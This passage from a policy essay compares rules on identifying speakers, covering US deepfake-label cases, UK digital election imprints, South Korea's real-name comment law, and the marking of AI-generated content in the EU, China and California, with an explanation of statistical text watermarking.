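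If a company has Smith's name in its records, the landlord may ask a court for it. American courts already handle such requests about anonymous posts online. In *Dendrite International v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court required the person asking to try to notify the anonymous writer, identify the exact statements at issue, and produce evidence for each part of the claim. The judge must then weigh the strength of the claim against the writer's right to speak anonymously. Many other courts have adopted some version of this test. Under it, Smith could stay anonymous if her complaint about the heating was true, but the landlord could learn her name if he could show that she had libelled him.

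### Labels on political deepfakes, 2024 to 2026

American judges have so far considered compulsory AI labels mostly in disputes about deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images of real people. Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name "Mr. Reagan", used an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice in a 2024 parody of one of her campaign advertisements. That September, California passed AB 2839, which, according to the Associated Press (2024), let "any person" sue for damages over election deepfakes. The law allowed parodies if they carried a label, and Kohls sued at once.

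Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law within weeks. In his *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024), he acknowledged that Kohls's videos contained demonstrably false information and that deepfakes pose significant risks, but he called the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel". The label had to be as large as the largest other text in the video and would have filled the screen on Kohls's videos. Mendez left in place only a requirement for spoken disclosures in audio recordings.

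He struck the law down in August 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They 'Kill the Joke'* (2025), he accepted that protecting elections was a compelling interest but found that the state had less restrictive ways to do it, and that the law both censored and compelled speech. The Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025) quotes his finding that the law discriminated by "content, viewpoint, and speaker".

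A companion law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove deceptive election content that people reported, unless it carried a label (Goldman, 2024). Mendez ruled against that law too, earlier the same month. But Legal Newsline reports that he did not decide the free speech question and that the ruling covered only the platforms X and Rumble. The ruling is therefore poor evidence about whether requiring a label is constitutional.

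Montana's 2025 law required disclaimers on election deepfakes in the sixty days before voting. Accountability in State Government, a political committee run by the former Republican legislator Dan Bartel, sent out mailers with altered photographs of candidates holding pride flags or wearing pronoun badges. Three of the candidates complained. They could easily identify the sender, so their grievance was about the pictures rather than a missing name. The state's commissioner of political practices eventually dismissed the complaints because the mailers were outlandish enough to count as satire (Ibrahim 2026, *Montana's anti-deepfakes law just hit a First Amendment roadblock*).

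Bartel's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (HLLI), who had also fought California's law, objected to the disclaimers themselves. HLLI's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* says that Montana "compels government-drafted disclaimers" and that its vague standards invite politically motivated enforcement. On 16 September 2026 Judge Susan Watters granted a preliminary injunction. The statute covered media made "with the intent to injure the reputation" of a candidate or party, so it restricted attacks more than praise. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, Watters reasoned that the law restricted speech by content and viewpoint and that, although protecting elections is a compelling interest, the law was not narrowly tailored to it.

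Her order protects only Bartel and his committee. It cleared the way for the advertisements they had planned for the general election, according to Lutey's *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (2026). Anyone else in Montana who left off the disclaimer still risked enforcement. Minnesota's law, which bans election deepfakes outright, also remained in force after an appeals court refused to suspend it in February 2026. Without endorsing the ban, the court found that a state legislator who challenged it had waited too long, sixteen months, to ask for an emergency order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

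The states have a better argument than their record in court suggests. The preamble to the Montana Legislature's *An Act Regulating the Use of Deepfakes in Election Communications* compares a deepfake to forcing a person to say or do something on video. A convincing deepfake attributes words to a real person who never spoke them, rather like a false imprint. Ohio had a separate ban on falsely identifying the source of a campaign statement, and in 1995 Stevens cited it as one of the state's more direct ways of fighting fraud, without deciding whether it was valid. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military honours, but the law professor Eugene Volokh told The Washington Times (2024) that this doesn't mean lies get as much protection as the truth, and that "maybe some courts will say it's different when it's a deepfake".

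A law limited to fakes that would fool a reasonable viewer would be closer to what Mendez called a scalpel. But if the commissioner was right about Bartel's mailers, such a law would not have covered most of them. The judges objected strongly to laws that singled out political criticism, so their rulings are little guide to a label that applies to AI content whatever its subject, such as the one in California's separate law on marking AI-generated content.

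### Whose speech is it?

Talley and McIntyre clearly had messages they wanted to convey, but it is less clear who is speaking when an AI system writes a message that nobody reads before it is sent.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs a chatbot service, after her fourteen-year-old son killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 federal judge Anne Conway wrote that she was not prepared to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", though she let the company raise its users' right to receive information. The companies involved agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never finally decided the question.

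Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the Constitution should protect most of what AI systems write. In their view, the people who build a system express themselves through how it answers, and its users have a right to read the answers and use them in their own speech. They don't claim that the software itself has rights. Peter Salib replied in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that a developer who doesn't know what a system will say, and may disagree with it, isn't communicating anything. In a 2024 case about social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related doubt about whether a platform that leaves its decisions about content to an AI tool is still making an expressive choice of its own.

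The argument from listeners' rights is the stronger half of Volokh, Lemley and Henderson's case because it doesn't depend on what the developer meant. But it protects a reader's access to the words, and naming the company that sent a message doesn't reduce that access. If anything, it gives the reader more information. The argument is therefore much better suited to opposing a ban on AI-written messages than to opposing an identification rule, where it is weak.

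If courts treat a provider as the speaker, they will have to decide what it must have known before a state can punish it. Minnesota's law on AI "nudification" makes companies liable regardless of what they knew, and Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, expects an appeal over it to bear on this question. Germany's highest court was willing to convict an editor who couldn't read the language of the offending article. American law has given intermediaries more protection. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court overturned a bookseller's conviction for stocking an obscene book, reasoning that a seller who is liable for books he hasn't read will stock only those he has had time to read.

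The strength of an agent's user's claim to anonymity depends largely on how closely the message follows what the user wanted to say. Stevens thought identifying a pamphlet's author was especially intrusive because it "reveals unmistakably the content of her thoughts on a controversial issue". That reasoning applies to the tenant who tells an agent what to write about her landlord, but not to Sage, which never chose to write to Rob Pike.

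## Name rules carried online in Britain and South Korea

In 2023, Britain extended an old rule for election leaflets to online posts. Campaigners must put their name and address on certain posts, where every voter can read them, but nobody checks the details first. South Korea's rule, introduced in 2007, applied to far more people. It made large websites verify the identity of everyone who posted a comment and keep the details on file, without showing them to readers.

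### Moving the election imprint onto the screen

Parliament has required names on printed election posters since 1883, in addition to the general duty on printers. An Act of 2000 introduced imprints for national parties, but that part did not take effect until 2007. The rule informs voters. It also helps officials trace a leaflet's cost to a campaigner whose spending the law limits, as Fisher explains in *Party finance*. The Electoral Commission, which regulates British elections, asked for digital imprints in 2003, but campaigners spent little online until the 2015 election.

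Scotland was the first part of the United Kingdom to require imprints online, for its independence referendum in 2014. Part 6 of the *Elections Act 2022* created a duty for the whole United Kingdom, which took effect on 1 November 2023. As on paper, the imprint must give the names and addresses of the promoter who arranges publication and anyone the promoter is acting for. The online rules have no equivalent of the printer, so a social media company need not be named and commits no offence if a campaigner leaves out the imprint.

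The Act treats paid and unpaid material differently. Anyone who pays for an online advertisement, including a private individual, must include an imprint at any time of year if the advertisement's main purpose is to influence support for a party, candidate, elected politician or referendum result. For unpaid posts, the duty covers only parties, candidates, elected politicians, registered campaign groups, and registered campaigners in referendums and recall petitions (votes on removing an MP). Most of these posts need an imprint only if they are meant to affect a particular election or petition. A parent who delivers leaflets for a candidate must have an imprint on them, but can post the same words on Facebook without one, as long as she doesn't pay to promote them and isn't posting on the candidate's behalf.

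Phone calls, text messages and journalism on news sites are exempt. So is anyone who shares a correctly labelled post without changing it.

The imprint must normally be part of the post, legible on any device, and must stay attached when others share it. If this is "not reasonably practicable", the campaigner may put the details somewhere directly accessible from the post. *Making elections more transparent?* (Dommett, Luke and Gordon, 2025) quotes the Commission's guidance that this exception depends on what the platform technically allows. Campaigners can't use it just because an imprint would spoil the design, weaken the message or take too long to add. When the exception applies, the details should usually be one click away.

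If the imprint is missing, the promoter and the person they acted for both commit an offence punishable by a fine. They have a defence if they followed the guidance, or if the cause was beyond their control and they had taken all reasonable steps. The Commission deals with material about parties and referendums, and the police deal with material about individual candidates. The Commission can also order the removal of a post, but only after taking some other formal step, such as imposing a penalty, and giving the publisher at least fourteen days to object. The 2024 general election campaign lasted six weeks, so a misleading post could easily have influenced voters before any such order took effect.

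### What campaigners did in 2024

Dommett and colleagues checked how well campaigners followed the rule at that election. They took one item in each of up to five formats from 298 national parties, local parties, candidates and registered campaign groups. The formats were Facebook advertisements and ordinary posts on Facebook, X, TikTok and Instagram. They used the first item from 3 July, the day before the vote, or, if there was none, the latest one from earlier that year. They judged that 991 of the resulting 1,140 items needed an imprint.

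| What the item contained | Items | Share of 991 |
|---|---|---|
| A legible imprint in the item itself, visible for more than five seconds | 56 | 5.7% |
| A legible imprint one click away | 286 | 28.9% |
| An imprint that failed at least one of these tests | 341 | 34.4% |
| No imprint | 308 | 31.1% |

The most common fault in the imprints was tiny text. Other imprints blended into the background or appeared briefly at the end of a video. Facebook advertisements carried an imprint more often than any other format, but more than half of those imprints were illegible. National parties included an imprint in 93% of their items and local parties in 63%, which suggests that professional staff helped.

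Between 5.7% and about 35% of campaigners obeyed the law, depending on how many had a good reason to put the imprint behind a link. The researchers found correct imprints inside posts on all four platforms, so many of the links were probably unnecessary. Their test was also lenient in one respect, because they viewed everything on desktop computers and the law requires an imprint to be legible on a phone.

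However, every item came from an account that the researchers already knew belonged to a party, a candidate or a registered group. A voter who reads a post on a party's official page doesn't need an imprint to know who is behind it. The audit measured how carefully known campaigners followed a formality, and it could not show how often people had deliberately hidden their identity. British printers complained about the same bias in enforcement in 1811.

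### Advice instead of penalties

The authorities didn't formally investigate or punish anyone over a digital imprint at the 2024 election, according to the *Electoral Integrity Programme Evaluation Year 2 Report*, which IFF Research produced for the UK government. The Electoral Commission received at least ten reports of suspect posts a day. Most of the reports that the police knew of came from campaigners, and few came from the public. Many of the reports to the Commission were mistaken, and an official there recalled that "a lot of it was candidates reporting on each other". The Commission didn't have enough staff to reply, so some people kept reporting legal posts.

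When a complaint was justified, the Commission and the police told the campaigner how to fix the post. One official said that in all but two cases people did so straight away. This treated honest mistakes much more gently than the 1799 penalty of £20 a copy, and rivals who complained could not gain a share of a penalty. But some enforcers were unsure of the rules. The duty applies mainly to social media, yet after the election police officers asked the Commission whether it applied there.

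The evaluation concluded that the authorities had found, investigated and sanctioned breaches "as appropriate". This conclusion is generous, since there were no formal investigations or sanctions, and it rests largely on interviews with the enforcers. MHCLG's own summary, *Electoral Integrity Programme evaluation* (2025), acknowledges that the evidence about campaigners was weak because nobody had asked for their views. Advice seems to have worked on the people who received it. But Dommett and colleagues found that nearly a third of the items lacked an imprint at the very end of the campaign, so the authorities had probably never contacted most of the offenders.

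Candidates' own accounts are a poor guide to compliance. In a Commission survey after the election, 86% of the candidates who replied said they understood the duty, and 69% said it was easy to meet. In the audit, 69% of candidates' items had some kind of imprint, but only 4% had one that was legible and in the post itself.

There is little sign that voters benefited. In a 2024 survey, 31% of adults in Great Britain were very or fairly certain that they could identify who had promoted digital campaign material, and 39% were not. In Scotland, which had used digital imprints on and off for ten years, only 24% were certain. Nobody had asked the question before, so these figures can't show whether the new duty helped. Most of the voters IFF interviewed knew very little about imprints. They liked the idea when they saw examples, and some trusted a post more if it had an imprint, but one voter pointed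 out that "you could easily photoshop that to say something else". Nobody verifies an imprint before the post appears.

The second purpose Fisher describes, checking what campaigners spend, remained untested. None of the Commission officials IFF interviewed knew of anyone using digital imprints for this purpose, although they had not yet received the campaigners' accounts.

Enforcement of the printed rule has been light too. Local Government Lawyer's list of outcomes from police-handled allegations about the 2011 elections includes a single leaflet imprint offence, which ended in a caution. Spotlight on Corruption's *Credible Deterrence* (2026) calculates that the number of investigations the Commission completes has fallen by 89% since 2019, and the value of its fines by 92%. Those figures cover all of political finance, but the decline makes it less likely that imprints will get more attention.

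### The Bill of 2026

The evidence from 2024 was still the best available when MPs began to consider changes. In February 2026 the Electoral Reform Society's *Briefing on Imprints* (2026) took its compliance figures from the same audit. The government introduced its Representation of the People Bill that month, and UK Parliament's *Representation of People Bill* (2026) lists the remaining Commons stages for 2 September.

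Small campaign groups that spend too little to register don't have to put imprints on unpaid posts. The UK government's *Imprints* (2026) calls this a loophole and proposes extending the duty to these groups, but not to individuals "simply expressing their political opinions online". Scotland already has an additional imprint duty for some unpaid posts. According to guidance held by the Scottish Parliament, campaign groups in Scotland must comply with this duty as well as the UK digital rules and the print rules.

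The exemption for individuals protects ordinary political conversation, and would protect someone like McIntyre in Britain. It also makes the rule harder to enforce. An anonymous page attacking a candidate may belong to a group, which would have to put an imprint on its posts, or to a single resident, who would not. An official can't tell which from the page, and so has to find out who runs it before knowing whether the missing imprint is an offence.

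The Bill would also make the Commission the main enforcer of all imprint rules, printed and digital, and let it refer cases to the police. This should help officers who weren't sure what the law covered. But the Bill would not by itself give the Commission the staff it lacked in 2024.

Full Fact's *Briefing on the Elections Bill* describes two other government plans. One would require campaign material to name the party it is affiliated with, though the government's summary of the Bill's imprint measures does not include this. The other would raise the Commission's maximum fine from £20,000 to £500,000. Spotlight on Corruption notes that even £500,000 is only about 2% of what each of the two largest parties spends on a campaign. The same fine would bankrupt most local groups, so the Commission would need to use its discretion much as magistrates did after 1811.

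### South Korea checks the commenters

South Korea passed its law in January 2007, after several incidents around 2005 in which anonymous posters exposed people's identities and attacked them viciously. The country had also seen a series of celebrity suicides that people blamed on malicious comments (Lee, 2012, *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*). Both main political camps supported the law.

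The Constitutional Court of Korea's *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5* (2023), an English translation of the Court's 2012 judgment, explains how the system worked. A website had to verify a user's identity before letting them post on a public bulletin board, which included comment sections. Most sites paid a credit-rating agency to do this. The user entered their name and resident registration number (a unique number the state gives each citizen), or details of a mobile phone or credit card, and the agency checked whether they matched. The user could then post under a nickname. The website had to keep the identity information for as long as the comment stayed online, which could be indefinitely, and for six months after that.

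At first the duty covered portals and sites for user-made content with at least 300,000 daily users, and news sites with at least 200,000. In January 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for every kind of site. The number of sites covered rose from 37 in 2008 to 153 in 2009. The penalty for ignoring an order to comply was a fine of up to 30 million won, imposed on the site and not on the commenter.

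The regulator, the Korea Communications Commission (KCC), did not count blogs, members-only sites and social networks as public bulletin boards. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2012* reported that Facebook and Twitter were exempt, while Cyworld, a competing Korean social network, was subject to the rule.

### Did people become more polite?

The law's supporters expected people to behave better if they knew the authorities could find them. The Court accepted this theory as reasonable, but noted that the KCC's own research had found no evidence of a significant fall in defamatory or insulting posts after the law took effect. This admission is more credible because the KCC was defending the law and had every reason to submit better results if it had any.

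It is still not proof that the law had no effect. The judgment gives neither the number of comments studied nor the size of any change, and a small improvement can easily go unnoticed in a small sample. Comparing comments from before and after 2007 would also make it hard to separate the law's effect from other changes online in those years, such as the arrival of smartphones and foreign social networks. The change of threshold in 2009 offered a better test. Researchers could compare abuse on sites with slightly more than 100,000 daily users, which had to start checking identities, with abuse on sites just below that number, which did not. They would also have to follow the users who left, because if the rudest ones moved to an exempt site, the regulated sites would look more polite even though the total amount of abuse was the same.

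Many people avoided the checks. The Next Web's *South Korea scraps law requiring use of real names online* (2012) called the rule unpopular and easy to circumvent. The Court described users moving to overseas websites and observed that someone with another person's name and registration number could post as that person. The record would then lead investigators to an innocent person, much as a false imprint could.

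### The theft and the ruling

In July 2011, hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of the portal Nate and of Cyworld, both run by SK Communications. South Korea's population was then about 50 million. Many Korean sites had asked for registration numbers at sign-up before 2007, so the law was not the only reason the company held so much information. But the law required large sites to keep identifying their users when they might otherwise have decided that keeping the data was more dangerous than useful.

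By then the law was already before the Constitutional Court. Three people had challenged it after trying and failing to comment anonymously on YouTube's Korean site and two Korean news sites in 2009 and 2010. The news website Media Today brought a separate case after the KCC added it to the list, complaining that the checks were expensive and had driven away readers who used to comment.

On 23 August 2012 the Court unanimously struck down the rule. It agreed that preventing abuse was a legitimate aim, but held that the state could do so in less intrusive ways. The police could usually trace an offender afterwards through an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Victims could ask a site to remove or temporarily block a post, and could sue. The Court acknowledged that an offender might use somebody else's computer, but said that an offender could likewise get around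 the real-name system by using somebody else's registration number.

The judges also thought the rule was far too broad. It applied all year to every subject and most major websites in order to catch a small minority, and in their view it treated all citizens "as if they are all potential wrongdoers". The list of sites was also unreliable, because the KCC chose them using estimates of visitor numbers and had no clear way to count a person who visited twice in a day.

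The Court weighed several harms against the doubtful benefit. Users who weren't sure what the law prohibited would probably keep quiet if they had to give their name and number first. Foreigners and Koreans living abroad often had no registration number, so they could not post. The stored information might leak, or the authorities might use it for purposes unrelated to the original check. The judgment doesn't mention the 2011 theft, but few readers would have thought the risk of a leak was hypothetical after that theft.

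The KCC had argued that the rule did not restrict anonymity because the public never saw the names. The Court disagreed. It defined anonymous speech as speaking "without disclosing one's identity to anyone", so having to tell the website was already a restriction. Critics of Benjamin Russell's policy at the *Massachusetts Centinel* had felt much the same in 1787. But the Court rejected the applicants' argument that the checks amounted to censorship before publication, because no official read comments or decided whether they could appear.

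The Court's reasoning is weakest where it relies on the police being able to trace people without the stored names, because internet companies can only help if they too have kept records. The choice was therefore partly between two kinds of stored records, though a thief could do much less with a log of connections than with a list of names and national identity numbers.

Some identity checks in South Korea survived the ruling. In January 2021, in its *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns*, the Court struck down a separate law that made news sites verify the identity of anyone who posted support for or opposition to a party or candidate. That law was nearly the reverse of the British approach, which exempts private individuals who post about an election for free. But Choi reports in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name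 System* that the Court later upheld identity checks on bulletin boards run by public institutions, by five votes to four.

### Harm from a published name and harm from a stored one

The British rule can expose campaigners to harassment, because a candidate or volunteer without an office may have to publish a home address that an angry voter could use immediately. Neither the 2024 audit nor the government's evaluation looked for cases of harassment, so there is no good estimate of how often it happens. The rule limits this risk by applying mainly to people who have chosen a public role or paid for an advertisement. It also doesn't require a central list of names, so a thief would gain little that wasn't already public.

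South Korea's rule let commenters hide their names from each other. An employee could criticise her company under a nickname without having her name displayed to her boss. But hackers or a dishonest employee of the website could steal the file that identified her, and investigators could ask for it. On the day of the ruling, the campaign group PSPD's *Welcoming the Constitutional Court’s Decision against Real Name Registration* (2012) called on portals to stop passing users' details to investigative agencies. Investigators could still request those details, because the Court had dismissed a challenge to the legal provision on such requests.

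The Court expected fear of punishment to silence lawful commenters. That fear also came from the stored record, because people knew who could get access to it. But the identity check itself excluded foreigners, and would have done so even if the websites had deleted every name immediately afterwards.

Verification made the Korean records more useful to investigators than a British imprint, where a campaigner can type anything, but also more valuable to thieves. A registry that made everyone who uses an AI agent prove their identity would also be more useful to investigators and more valuable to thieves. A list of the companies that operate agents would contain far less private information.

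Speakers can also withdraw their details more easily in Britain than they could in South Korea. A British campaigner who regrets publishing an address can delete the post, although copies may survive. A Korean website had to keep a commenter's identity on file for six months after the comment was deleted.

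## Marks on AI-generated content in Europe, China and California

South Korea's law made websites find out who was posting. The European Union, China and California instead require the companies whose AI systems make content to mark it. The mark may record only that a machine made the item, or it may also name the provider and give the item its own number. A mark with a name and a number works much like a printer's imprint. None of the three laws requires the mark to name the user, although Chinese companies have to keep records that can be used to trace the user.

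### What the European mark contains

Under Article 50 of the AI Act, providers of AI systems must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and must put a machine-readable mark on synthetic audio, images, video and text. Deployers, the Act's term for those who use an AI system under their own authority, must visibly label deepfakes, and also any AI-written text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, points out that people who use an AI system for personal, non-professional purposes don't count as deployers.

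The machine-readable mark has to make the content detectable as "artificially generated or manipulated". The Act does not require any information about who made the content. The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) fills in the details. Signatories "will" record in the metadata (information stored in a file alongside the content) whether AI made or altered the content, digitally sign this record and add an invisible watermark. They are only "encouraged" to include the time and the names of the system and the company.

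A European mark therefore doesn't legally have to include a name. In practice, signed metadata will often identify a company, because checking a digital signature requires a certificate, which normally names the organisation that holds it. But that organisation may be a specialist marking firm rather than the AI provider, since the code lets providers rely on other companies' tools.

Under the code, signatories should leave privacy-sensitive information out of the metadata unless it is strictly necessary or the user requests it. WITNESS (2026), a group that helps people document human rights abuses on video, had asked for a similar limit. Providers may log their systems' output so that they can check an item later, but the code does not require them to do this or to keep users' prompts.

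Text on public matters needs no label if someone has reviewed it and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it, so a publisher can take responsibility for a text instead of labelling it. According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, the European Commission expects a substantive review, and the exemption is lost if AI materially changes the text after the reviewer signs off. The German law of 1874 had no such conditions, so newspapers could hire editors who did no editing. Even under the EU rules, an investigator may struggle to tell whether a reviewer read the text or only clicked a button.

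The Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) add a duty for AI agents that is not in the wording of Article 50. An agent that acts autonomously must also disclose on whose behalf it is acting. According to Stephenson Harwood, it must repeat this at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports back. William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published* notes that the guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

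If the courts accept this reading, Europe will have something close to a naming duty for agents. An agent like the one that wrote to Rob Pike would have to reveal that it was working for Sage, but an agent that wrote to a tenant's neighbours about the heating would also have to identify the tenant. The guidelines apply only to interactions in real time or nearly so, and it is debatable whether that includes an email that someone opens the next morning.

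### California's imprint for pictures and sound

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024 and rewrote much of it in September 2026 through SB 1000. Under the text published by CalMatters (2026), a provider must put a hidden mark in the images, video and audio that its system creates or alters. The mark has to convey the provider's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. It may contain these details or link to a permanent website that has them.

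This is the nearest of the three to a printer's imprint, although people need software to read it. But the marking duty does not cover text (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026), so the email to Pike would not have needed a mark.

The original Act also required providers to offer users a visible label. SB 1000 removed this requirement, and the legislature explained that conflicting visible and hidden information damages trust. A viewer will now learn that AI made a picture only if the provider chooses to add a label, or if the website reads the hidden mark and displays the result.

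A companion law, AB 2713 (CalMatters, 2026), applies from 1 January 2027 to social networks, search engines and similar platforms with more than two million monthly users. These platforms must look for marks, show users whether AI made or substantially altered an item, and name the system that did it. They may not knowingly remove the marks. These duties cover only marks compatible with widely adopted technical standards. SB 1000 requires providers to make their marks compatible with widely recognised industry standards, so platforms should normally be able to read compliant marks.

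California's law protects users' identities. Providers must offer a free tool that checks whether their own system made an item, but the tool may reveal personal information only if the person concerned has expressly agreed after being warned that the information can't be retracted from copies already in circulation. Platforms don't have to keep or display personal information.

The unique identifier could still lead to a user if the provider records which account produced each item, because a court could order the provider to look up the identifier. But the Act doesn't require such records, whereas British printers in 1799 had to write the customer's name on a copy of each job.

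The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A provider that left out its marks for thirty days would owe at least $150,000. It is unclear from the text whether a court could also count every unmarked picture. If it could, the penalty for ten thousand pictures would be $50 million, much as a penalty of £20 a copy once threatened to ruin printers of handbills. The original Act exempted systems with a million or fewer monthly users, but SB 1000 dropped that threshold, so the same rates now apply to a hobbyist whose generator is open to the public in California.

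### China's content numbers and user records

The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other government bodies issued the *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* in March 2025, along with a mandatory technical standard, GB 45438-2025. The rules require both visible and hidden marks. Visible marks are required on content that might confuse or mislead the public, such as chatbot text, imitated voices and realistic faces. The height of the lettering on an image must be at least 5% of the image's shorter side. An audio clip can carry either a spoken notice or a rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code.

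The hidden mark goes into the file's metadata. It must identify the content as AI-generated and include the provider's name or code and a number for the item. When someone uploads the file, the platform must check for this mark and add its own name or code and another number. An investigator can therefore learn which company made the file and which platform spread it.

Platforms must also sort uploads into three groups. If they find a hidden mark, they must tell readers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no mark but the uploader declares that AI made the content, they must tell readers that it may be AI-generated. If there is no mark or declaration but the platform detects signs of AI, it must label the content as suspected of being AI-generated. The third group is a sensible response to people who remove marks, but detection software makes mistakes, so some people will see the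 label on work they made themselves.

Users can ask for a copy without the visible label. The provider may agree after making clear that the user is now responsible for labeling it, and must then keep a record of the recipient for at least six months. The Act of 1799 also required printers to keep their customers' names for six months.

The mark does not include the user's name, but since January 2023 China has required companies that offer such services to verify users' real identities, for example through a phone number or identity card, before letting them publish. An official who has a content number can probably identify the user by asking the provider or the platform. This resembles the South Korean system and carries the same risks of theft and of frightening lawful speakers, except that the file itself contains a number from which to start the search.

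| What the law requires | EU Act and code | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden mark showing AI origin | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Provider's name in the mark | Encouraged | Name or code | Yes |
| Number for each item | No | Yes | Yes |
| Marks on text | Yes, with exceptions | Yes | No |
| Visible label | Deepfakes and some public-interest text | Content that may mislead | Not from providers |
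| User's name in the mark | No | No | No |

### Dates and early enforcement

China's measures took effect first, on 1 September 2025. In February 2026 the Cyberspace Administration reported that it had acted against more than 13,000 accounts and removed over half a million items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content. These figures show that officials were active, but not what share of unlabelled content the campaign reached or how much of it would have been lawful with a label.

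Article 50 has applied in the EU since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July, kept that date for most of the duties (The DPO Centre). It gave extra time only for machine-readable marks on systems already on the market. The Commission had proposed a grace period until 2 February 2027 (CMS, *Digital omnibus on AI*), but the final one ended on 2 December 2026 (Faegre Drinker). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. As of early December, regulators have had only a few days in which they could penalise the makers of older systems for missing marks.

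By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed the European code, 103 of them for the section on marking, according to the European Commission. The 103 include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The image generator Midjourney and Elon Musk's xAI were not on the list. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must convince each country's regulator that their own methods are adequate.

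California's AI Transparency Act was originally due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but a law of October 2025 moved the date to 2 August 2026 (Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025)). The duty to offer a visible label lasted 59 days before SB 1000 removed it. SB 1000 also ended any lawsuit that officials had already begun over conduct the amended law allows. Only the attorney general and local government lawyers can sue, so California has no equivalent of the common informer.

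### One image, from generator to upload

Suppose someone asks an image generator for a picture of a flooded high street. The generator may add a watermark by changing many of the pixels very slightly, in a pattern that people can't see but software from the generator's maker can recognise.

The system then calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the protected data. It writes a statement that AI made the picture, perhaps with the name of the system and the time, and includes the hash. It signs the statement with the provider's secret key and stores the statement and signature in the file. The best-known standard for such statements is from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The European code does not name a standard, but IPTC considers C2PA's the only technology that meets the code's requirements for signed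 metadata.

After the user downloads the picture, anyone with the file can use checking software to recalculate the hash and test the signature against the provider's public certificate. If both match, the file has not changed since the provider signed it. If the user crops the picture, the hash no longer matches, although good editing software can record the crop and add its own signature.

The user then uploads the picture to a social network, which usually compresses it and saves a new copy. If the network reads the metadata first, it can show a label. The signed statement disappears if the network saves only the pixels or if somebody takes a screenshot. The watermark may survive both and, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, can help a checker find another copy of the statement stored elsewhere. This is why the European code normally requires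 both techniques for pictures.

A valid signature is good evidence of which company's system produced a file, but it doesn't identify the customer unless someone has added the customer's name. If a picture has no signed statement in its metadata, a checker can't tell whether a camera took it, a generator made it without marking it, or a website removed the metadata.

As of November 2026, a fact-checker looking for a watermark might still have had to try one company's tool after another. The European code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to fix this, either by passing queries between their tools or by adding a public sign that shows which tool to use.

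### Counting favoured words

Text that someone copies from a chat window carries no metadata, so developers have to hide the mark in the choice of words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping, Wen and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known method. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. Before each choice, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary at random into favoured and unfavoured tokens. It then makes the favoured ones slightly more likely. The division changes at every step, so readers don't notice the same words coming up too often.

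Someone with the key can recreate each division and count how many tokens in a text were favoured. If half the vocabulary is favoured at every step, a person who knows nothing of the key will pick a favoured token about half the time. The test measures how far the actual count is from that expectation:

z = (favoured tokens found − favoured tokens expected) / √(number of tokens × ½ × ½)

If the software finds 140 favoured tokens in a text of 200, where about 100 would be expected by chance, then z = (140 − 100) / √(200 × ¼) ≈ 5.7. An unmarked text would score that high by chance about once in 130 million tries, so a model with this watermark very likely produced most of the text.

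Shorter texts give much weaker evidence. If 35 of 50 tokens are favoured, the share is still 70%, but z is only 2.8, and one unmarked text in a few hundred would score as high. Rewriting also weakens the evidence. If somebody replaces half of the 200 tokens with their own words, the count should fall to around 120, which also gives a z of 2.8. The European code exempts very short text from watermarking. It requires watermarking above 200 tokens, but states that it may be less reliable there than in very long text. Signatories can also restrict the tests for ordinary text to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers.

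Whoever runs the test must choose a threshold. At z = 4, which requires at least 129 favoured tokens out of 200, the test would wrongly flag about 30 in every million unmarked texts. That error rate might be acceptable for sorting posts on a website, but a university should also look for other evidence before accusing a student.

The watermark score can't show who used the model, because a service normally marks every customer's text with the same key. It also can't show whether the customer had the model write the whole text or polish a draft. Historians have the same difficulty with damaged type, which can lead them to a printer's shop but not to whoever ordered the pamphlet. A developer could make the watermark identify the customer by giving each one a different key, but none of the three laws requires this.

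Watermarking doesn't seem to make AI-generated text worse. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri et al., 2024) describes a live trial with nearly 20 million responses from Google's Gemini, in which users rated responses with and without the watermark about equally. Providers therefore can't object that a text watermark must make their product worse. Some text leaves little room for a watermark, though, because a model that quotes a law or writes computer code often has only one correct next token. The Commission's guidelines exempt source code from marking.

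### Removing and forging marks

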